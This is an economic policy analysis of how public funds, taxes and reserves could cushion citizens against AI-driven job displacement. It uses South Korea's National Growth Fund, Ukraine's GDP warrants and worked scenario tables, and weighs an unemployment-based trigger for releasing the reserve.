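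Payments on the warrants Ukraine issued in 2015 depended mainly on whether yearly growth exceeded 3 percent. Russia's full-scale invasion shrank the economy by about 29 percent in 2022. Growth of 5.5 percent in 2023 then triggered a payment, even though output was still a quarter below its pre-war level. Ukraine did not make the $665 million payment due in June 2025, and that December the holders agreed to exchange the warrants for new bonds.

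Both problems have a technical solution. A public claim should depend on the level of wages or output compared with a long-run trend, so that a partial recovery doesn't count as a boom. An independent body should measure that level with a method fixed in advance. Keeping these rules would be harder than writing them, because the government that owes the money can usually change the law.

### Why private insurers stay away

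Car insurers can predict their costs because one driver's accident rarely causes another's. Suppose an insurer covers a million workers, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, claims will come to about $1 billion almost every year. Now suppose instead that AI puts 20 percent of the workers out of a job in one year out of ten, with each losing $50,000, and that nobody loses anything in the other nine. Claims still average $1 billion a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion ready for the bad year. Investors would want to be paid for keeping that money available.

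Private insurers are too small to cover wage losses on a national scale. If displacement cut American wages by 10 percent, workers would lose about $1.2 trillion a year. American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital at the end of 2024, and they need it for fires, storms and accidents. Much of it is invested in shares and company bonds, which would lose value in a bust.

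Workers also often know more than an insurer about their own prospects. The economist Nathan Hendren found in 2017 that this advantage is enough to prevent a private market in ordinary unemployment insurance. People who expect to lose their jobs are the most eager to buy, which drives up the price and deters everyone else. A contract based on national wages would avoid this problem, but it would pay people who kept their jobs the same as people who lost them.

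Owners of AI companies would be the natural sellers of insurance against a boom that displaced workers, since they would have the profits to pay claims, but they could not credibly insure against a bust. Any policy against displacement also has to last for decades, and few buyers would trust a young AI company to exist that long.

### South Korea's state takes the first loss

That leaves the state as the most likely insurer. South Korea is already testing one form of state protection through its National Growth Fund, which is meant to invest 150 trillion won (more than $100 billion) in AI, chips and other advanced industries over five years. The government's money absorbs losses first to encourage private investors to join (Financial Services Commission, *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion*, 2025).

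Ordinary savers can buy into a small part of the programme. The government planned to raise 1.2 trillion won from them in two rounds and add 240 billion won to absorb losses first, according to Jun (2026), in *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns*. The table shows how much of the losses the 240 billion won would cover if the money is fully invested and all the assets fall together. It leaves out the small amounts that fund managers also put at risk.

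| Fall in assets | Savers' loss without the cushion | Savers' loss with the cushion | State's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 144 billion won |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 240 billion won |
| 47.6%, as the KOSPI fell | 47.6% | 37% | 240 billion won |

The cushion protects savers well against small losses but poorly against a crash. In the fund's first three months, to 11 September 2026, savers gained 0.5 percent overall, even though some of the ten sub-funds lost as much as 19.86 percent (박, 2026, *국민참여성장펀드 첫 수익률 0.5%…자펀드 최대 20% 손실에도 정부가 방어*). About half the money was still in cash, which also limited the losses. Jun reports that savers' units had at one point fallen 3.9 percent below their starting price. The published price already includes the state's help, according to NewsTomato's *국민성장펀드 2차 앞두고…당국 "1차 손실방어 현황 필요하면 공개* (2026), so savers can't tell from it how much the underlying investments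 have lost.

The state's help goes to people who have money to invest. Half of the second round was reserved for lower-income savers for a week, but they bought only 26.5 percent of what the fund sold (안, 2026, *2차 국민참여성장펀드 완판 실패...목표액 86.6% 판매 그쳐*). Savers must also leave their money in for five years (Financial News, 2026, *Even with a 20% Loss, Principal Is Guaranteed*), so someone who loses a job can't withdraw anything.

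The state has much more at risk in the rest of the programme. Half of the 150 trillion won is to come from government-guaranteed bonds, according to the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). If investments financed by those bonds lost 30 percent, the shortfall would be 22.5 trillion won, or about 3 percent of the government's yearly budget. South Korea also plans a separate 20 trillion won sovereign wealth fund for many of the same domestic industries (Lee, *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries*, 2026).

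These losses would probably come when tax revenue was falling. In 2023, when the chip industry's profits slumped, South Korea collected 56.4 trillion won less tax than it had budgeted. The government can borrow to cover such a gap, but taxpayers who never invested in the fund would then be paying for other people's investment losses.

Banks are not an independent backstop either. South Korea has started raising money from banks, insurers and securities firms for a 10.76 trillion won fund that would buy shares to steady the market. Lee reports no sign so far of direct government funding. The five big financial groups that contribute would have less to lend in the slump, and the fund equals only 0.25 percent of the share market's value. The National Growth Fund plans to invest more than 10 trillion won in AI-related industries in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to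 invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). Buying after a large fall could be profitable, but it increases what the state could lose if the slump continues.

A government could protect savers better in a crash by reversing the order. Savers would bear the first 20 percent of any fall, which many could tolerate, and the state would cover the rest. This is the same protection as the put option, with taxpayers as the seller. If a $7 trillion American fund fell 53 percent, the government would owe $2.3 trillion. With a cushion proportional to South Korea's, the government would lose about $1.2 trillion and savers $2.5 trillion. In both cases the government would need to set money aside beforehand or find willing lenders during the crash.

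## Four designs under three AI outcomes: a worked comparison

The funds, taxes and guarantees described so far went through different crashes in different countries, so their records are hard to compare. This section uses a simple calculation to compare four designs under the same three AI outcomes. The results are illustrations, not forecasts, because they depend on round numbers that others could reasonably change.

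### The designs and the assumptions

Three of the designs start with $20,000 per citizen. That comes to $6.8 trillion for 342 million Americans, close to the size of the Sanders fund. With a donation like OpenAI's reported $42.6 billion, every figure would be 1/160 as large.

| Design | What it holds | What it pays each year |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | Only AI shares | 5% of current value, much like the Sanders bill |
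| World portfolio | 70% world shares, 30% bonds, as in Norway | 5% of a five-year average, much like Alaska |
| Gradual sale | AI shares, sold over five years to buy the world portfolio, plus a $1,600 safe reserve | 4% of a five-year average, plus the reserve when unemployment jumps |
| Tax and borrowing | Nothing | Revenue from a tax on AI profits, topped up to $1,000 by borrowing |

The tax raises $1,000 per citizen in an ordinary year, the same as 5 percent of $20,000. The reserve starts at two years of payouts.

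Each design pays once a year for eight years. Two ordinary years come first, and the shock hits between the second and third payments.

| Outcome | AI shares and tax revenue | World portfolio | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment bust | −53% | −34.1% | Low for three payments, then full recovery |
| AI boom with displacement | +100% | +20% | Gains last |
| Displacement without AI profits | −53% | −35% | No recovery |

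The bust figures come from Norway's stress test, in which shares fall 53 percent and bonds rise 10 percent. The portfolio, with 70 percent in shares and 30 percent in bonds, therefore loses 34.1 percent, close to the 35 percent loss for Norway's own fund. In the boom, the world portfolio gains because it already contains AI companies. The assumption that AI shares double in value is slightly cautious compared with the 2.35-fold rise implied by the model in *Hedging the Singularity*.

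Apart from these shocks, all investments earn 3 percent a year after inflation, which is Norway's estimate for a similar mix. The reserve earns 1 percent and the government borrows at 2 percent, also after inflation. These two rates roughly match the baseline in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, where inflation settles at 2.2 percent, three-month government debt pays about 3.1 percent and ten-year debt pays 4.1 percent.

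The averages count the fund as worth $20,000 in the years before it existed. In all three outcomes, unemployment rises enough to release half the reserve in year 3 and the rest in year 4, and nobody refills it. The calculation ignores trading costs, rebalancing and any effect of the fund's sales on prices. All amounts are per citizen, after inflation, and rounded to the nearest $10.

### The investment bust

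| Year | AI shares | World portfolio | Gradual sale | Tax and borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $980 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 3 (slump) | $450 | $920 | $1,540 | $1,000 |
| 4 (slump) | $440 | $840 | $1,470 | $1,000 |
| 5 (slump) | $430 | $760 | $550 | $1,000 |
| 6 | $900 | $730 | $490 | $1,000 |
| 7 | $880 | $700 | $430 | $1,000 |
| 8 | $860 | $730 | $440 | $1,000 |
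| Lowest payment | $430 | $700 | $430 | $1,000 |
| Total paid | $5,930 | $6,670 | $6,520 | $8,000 |
| Left after year 8 | $16,320 | $15,640 | $11,760 | Debt of $1,720 |

The fund of AI shares pays least in the three years when people are most likely to be out of work. The world portfolio pays $1,200 more over those years, and its lowest payment comes in year 7, after prices have recovered. The two end up almost equal when payments and remaining assets are added together, so in this outcome the world portfolio's protection costs almost nothing.

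Gradual sale pays by far the most in the slump because it has a reserve, but it ends up with the smallest fund. It still holds three-fifths of its AI shares when the crash comes, and it keeps selling them at the bottom. In the recovery, $100 left in AI shares grows to $213, while $100 moved into the world portfolio grows to $152. Gradual sale beats AI shares in the bust only if a dollar in the slump is worth more than about 2.8 times as much as a dollar in other years. In Chen's model, a slump dollar is worth nearly that much if the losses fall on a quarter of people, but far less if everyone shares them equally.

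Tax and borrowing looks best, but that depends on two generous assumptions. The AI companies have to make enough profit to pay $342 billion a year in tax, though several currently lose money. Lenders also have to provide about $180 billion a year during the slump, on top of whatever the government borrows to replace other lost taxes. The debt of $1,720 per citizen comes to about $590 billion. The tax would still be raising $1,000 per citizen a year at that point, so the debt isn't directly comparable with the value left in a fund.

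A bust could also come with rising interest rates. Norges Bank Investment Management warns that several of its scenarios could happen at once and cause larger losses than any one alone. If bonds lost 15 percent instead of gaining 10, the world portfolio would fall by 41.6 percent, and the government would be borrowing just as investors were selling its debt.

### The boom, and the price of protection

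| Year | AI shares | World portfolio | Gradual sale | Tax and borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $980 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $1,910 | $1,030 | $1,720 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $1,870 | $1,050 | $1,830 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $1,830 | $1,070 | $1,100 | $2,000 |
| 6 | $1,790 | $1,090 | $1,190 | $2,000 |
| 7 | $1,760 | $1,110 | $1,280 | $2,000 |
| 8 | $1,720 | $1,090 | $1,260 | $2,000 |
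| Lowest payment | $980 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Total paid | $12,870 | $8,430 | $9,960 | $14,000 |
| Left after year 8 | $32,640 | $19,690 | $29,430 | No debt |

Owning the world portfolio instead of AI shares costs each citizen about $17,390 in this outcome, counting both smaller payments and a smaller fund. Selling the AI shares gradually costs $6,110, because the fund still owns most of them when they double.

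The world portfolio also barely helps displaced workers here. Its payment rises by only $30 in the year AI takes off, because other shares barely move and the five-year average delays the gain. A steady payment is therefore a much weaker hedge against displacement by an AI boom than AI shares are.

Averaging the tables to pick a winner would be a mistake. If only the boom and a permanent 53 percent fall were possible, and the boom had a 35 percent chance, AI shares would on average break even and the world portfolio would lose 16 percent. That gap comes from the chosen shocks, in which the portfolio loses more in the bad case than it gains in the good one, so it is not evidence of what investors can expect.

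### Displacement without AI profits

| Year | AI shares | World portfolio | Gradual sale | Tax and borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $980 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $450 | $920 | $1,540 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $440 | $840 | $1,470 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $430 | $750 | $550 | $1,000 |
| 6 | $420 | $660 | $460 | $1,000 |
| 7 | $410 | $570 | $360 | $1,000 |
| 8 | $400 | $550 | $340 | $1,000 |
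| Lowest payment | $400 | $550 | $340 | $1,000 |
| Total paid | $4,540 | $6,290 | $6,310 | $8,000 |
| Left after year 8 | $7,670 | $9,740 | $7,440 | Debt of $3,340 |

No design handles this outcome well, because a reserve or an average can only cover a temporary shortfall. Gradual sale pays generously for two years, but by year 8 it pays less than the fund of AI shares. The world portfolio holds up best among the funds, mainly because it was never invested entirely in AI.

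The steady $1,000 under tax and borrowing is misleading here, because the tax now raises only $470 and the government borrows the other $530 every year, with no recovery expected. By year 8 it has borrowed about $1.1 trillion. It could cut the payment in half or tax something else, such as the profits of companies that use cheap AI, if they keep those profits.

### How fast to sell a donated stake

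Selling gradually is meant to avoid both a fire sale and a permanent bet on one industry. Only the speed of the sale varies in the next table. The boom column shows total payments plus the value left after year 8.

| Sale of the AI shares | Paid in the three slump years of the bust | Left after the bust | Paid plus left in the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first day | $3,680 | $15,450 | $27,680 |
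| Over five years | $3,560 | $11,760 | $39,390 |
| Over five years, pausing in slumps | $3,560 | $15,800 | $39,390 |
| Over eight years | $3,530 | $13,360 | $42,320 |

The speed of the sale hardly affects payments during the slump, which depend mostly on the reserve and the five-year average, but it greatly affects how much remains. An immediate sale protects best against the bust but misses most of the gains from the boom. The eight-year sale does better than the five-year sale in both columns because it sells fewer shares at the bottom.

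Pausing sales while unemployment is high adds about $4,000 to the fund in the bust. With the pause, gradual sale beats AI shares in that outcome even if a dollar is worth the same in every year. But the pause relies on AI shares recovering. If they halved again during year 4 and the world portfolio held steady, a fund that had paused would lose about $3,170 per citizen, while one that had kept selling would lose about $1,060. A rule could limit the pause to, say, two years, so that managers couldn't wait indefinitely for prices to recover.

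The schedule should also specify a number of shares rather than an amount of money. In year 3, a fifth of the original shares would fetch about $4,240 in a calm market and $1,990 after the crash. A fund required to raise $4,000 a year would have to sell about twice as many shares after the crash as in a calm market.

The US Treasury sold the 7.7 billion Citigroup shares from its bank rescue this way between April and December 2010, mostly in small daily amounts under a plan set in advance, and raised about $32 billion. Selling a $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI would be a similar task once the company's shares traded publicly, but selling $6.8 trillion over five years would require buyers for about $1.4 trillion a year. If the sales pushed the price down by a tenth, citizens would lose up to $2,000 each, more than the whole reserve.

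### A bigger reserve or a longer slump

In the slump, payments depend mainly on the reserve. The five-year sale continues without a pause, and half the reserve is again paid out in each of years 3 and 4.

| Reserve at the start | Paid in the three slump years of the bust | Left after the bust | Paid plus left in the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,920 | $13,610 | $40,110 |
| Two years of payouts ($1,600) | $3,560 | $11,760 | $39,390 |
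| Four years of payouts ($3,200) | $5,200 | $9,920 | $38,680 |

Each extra two years of payouts adds about $1,640 in the slump and costs about $700 in the boom. This is cheap protection compared with swapping the whole fund for a world portfolio, which costs $17,390.

The reserve could protect the unemployed far better if only they received it. Half of the two-year reserve is about $280 billion. That is $820 for every American, or roughly $16,400 for each of the 17 million people who would be out of work at 10 percent unemployment. Paying only the unemployed may be hard to justify politically for a fund that promises everyone an equal stake, but the fund could pay the regular amount to everyone and the reserve only to people who have lost work.

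No reserve of this size lasts through a long slump. The table shows the lowest payment and what is left after year 8 if prices in the bust stay low for one, three or six payments. In the one-payment slump, the gradual-sale fund releases only half its reserve.

| Design | One payment | Three payments | Six payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $450; $16,320 left | $430; $16,320 left | $400; $7,670 left |
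| World portfolio | $830; $15,930 left | $700; $15,640 left | $560; $9,910 left |
| Gradual sale | $620; $15,370 left | $430; $11,760 left | $340; $7,480 left |
| Tax and borrowing | $1,000; $590 debt | $1,000; $1,720 debt | $1,000; $3,340 debt |

A fund of AI shares can get through three bad years without lasting damage because it cuts payments immediately and sells little. The other designs keep payments up, which leaves them worse off later. The downturn may also last longer than three years. In the severe recession scenario that the Federal Reserve uses to test banks, share prices fall 58 percent and are still 18 percent below their starting level after more than three years.

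### An unemployment rule that releases the reserve

A reserve needs a rule for deciding when the slump has begun. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the government automatically send money to everyone once the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The average smooths out random monthly changes. Comparing it with a recent low, instead of a fixed rate such as 6 percent, allows for changes in the normal level of unemployment over time.

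A second payment would follow a year later only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 points since the rule fired. Once unemployment had peaked, later payments would shrink according to

*A* = (*u* − *u*₀ − 2)/(*u*ₘ − *u*₀ − 2)

*A* is the payment as a fraction of the first one, *u* is current unemployment, *u*₀ is its level when the rule was triggered, and *u*ₘ is its peak. In the Federal Reserve's recession scenario, for example, unemployment averages 5.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 1.8 points above the previous year's low, so the rule is triggered at once.

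| First quarter of | Unemployment | Rise since the rule fired | Payment compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.9% | – | 100% |
| 2027 | 9.5% | 3.6 points | 100% |
| 2028 | 9.4% | 3.5 points | 71% |
| 2029 | 8.0% | 2.1 points | 5% |

A reserve worth two years of payouts would run out before the third payment, with unemployment still at 9.4 percent. Using monthly figures would trigger the rule earlier, at a lower unemployment rate, which would increase the later payments and the gap.

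The rule has a good record of spotting recessions. By Sahm's calculation, it would have fired on average within three months of the start of the past six recessions, and four months into the one that began in late 2007. Unemployment figures also come out quickly, whereas governments often revise output figures. Sahm suggests thinking of the payments as a rainy-day fund that saves in good times, which closely resembles the reserve here.

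A public fund that already paid every citizen each year would also make stimulus payments easier to send, because it would have everyone's payment details on file. In 2008 the tax authority needed about 60 days to program its systems for stimulus payments, and 17 percent of the 20 million people on Social Security or veterans' benefits were eligible but never received one.

The rule can give false alarms. Unemployment rose from 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 4.2 percent a year later, enough to trigger the rule, but the economy was growing at a 3.3 percent annual rate. Immigration had brought in many new job seekers. A fund that released half its reserve at the first signal and held the rest until the 2-point test was met would have released only half by mistake.

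### Displacement that the unemployment rate misses

The opposite error is more worrying for an AI fund. The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can stay flat if displaced workers stop looking.

Suppose the United States has a labour force of 170 million, with 6.8 million unemployed, and AI then puts another 2 million people out of work.

| Displaced workers who keep looking | Unemployment rate | Does the rule fire? |
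|---|---|---|
| All | 5.2% | Yes |
| Half | 4.6% | Yes |
| A quarter | 4.3% | No |
| None | 4.0% | No |

The same 2 million people have lost their jobs in every row, but if more than about 60 percent of them stop looking for work, the reserve stays locked. In displacement without AI profits, the gradual-sale fund would then pay $730 in year 3 and $650 in year 4, instead of $1,540 and $1,470. Sahm considered whether people leaving the labour market could distort the signal and found it reliable at the start of past recessions. Job losses from AI might not follow the same pattern, especially if they mainly affect older office workers who can afford to retire early. Retirements had a similar effect in Alaska in 2016, keeping unemployment almost flat while thousands of jobs disappeared.

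Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Welcome to the new zero* that American unemployment fell in November 2026 despite the job losses because the labour force shrank by 178,000. It had shrunk by a million over the year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Economists attribute the decline mostly to lower immigration and an ageing population rather than AI. With so few new workers arriving, the country can lose jobs for months without unemployment rising. The *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* was zero in October.

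The rule would also miss slow displacement. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points every year, the rate would be 2 points higher after five years, but it would never be 0.5 points above its low of the previous 12 months. Comparing it with the low of the past three years would detect the rise after about 15 months, but an ordinary recession would keep a three-year rule switched on for longer.

The rule also doesn't respond when people keep their jobs but earn less. Hourly pay rose 3 percent in the year to November while prices rose about 3.7 percent, so the average worker's hourly pay bought less even as unemployment fell.

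One remedy is to add a second trigger based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. About 130 million Americans are in this age group, so if all 2 million displaced workers belonged to it, the share would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, whether or not they kept looking for work. Ageing affects this measure much less than it affects the whole labour force. Another option is to compare total wages with their long-run trend, which would also pick up pay cuts and shorter hours. However, statisticians revise wage figures, and inflation can distort them.

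OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* recommends support that expands automatically when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds", but specifies neither a measure nor a number. Choosing them is hard because nobody can reliably tell whether a particular worker lost a job to AI or to something else. A trigger that ignores the cause avoids this problem. Releasing the money when either unemployment or the employment share crosses its threshold would miss fewer displaced workers, but it would also cause more false alarms, each leaving less in the reserve for the next slump.
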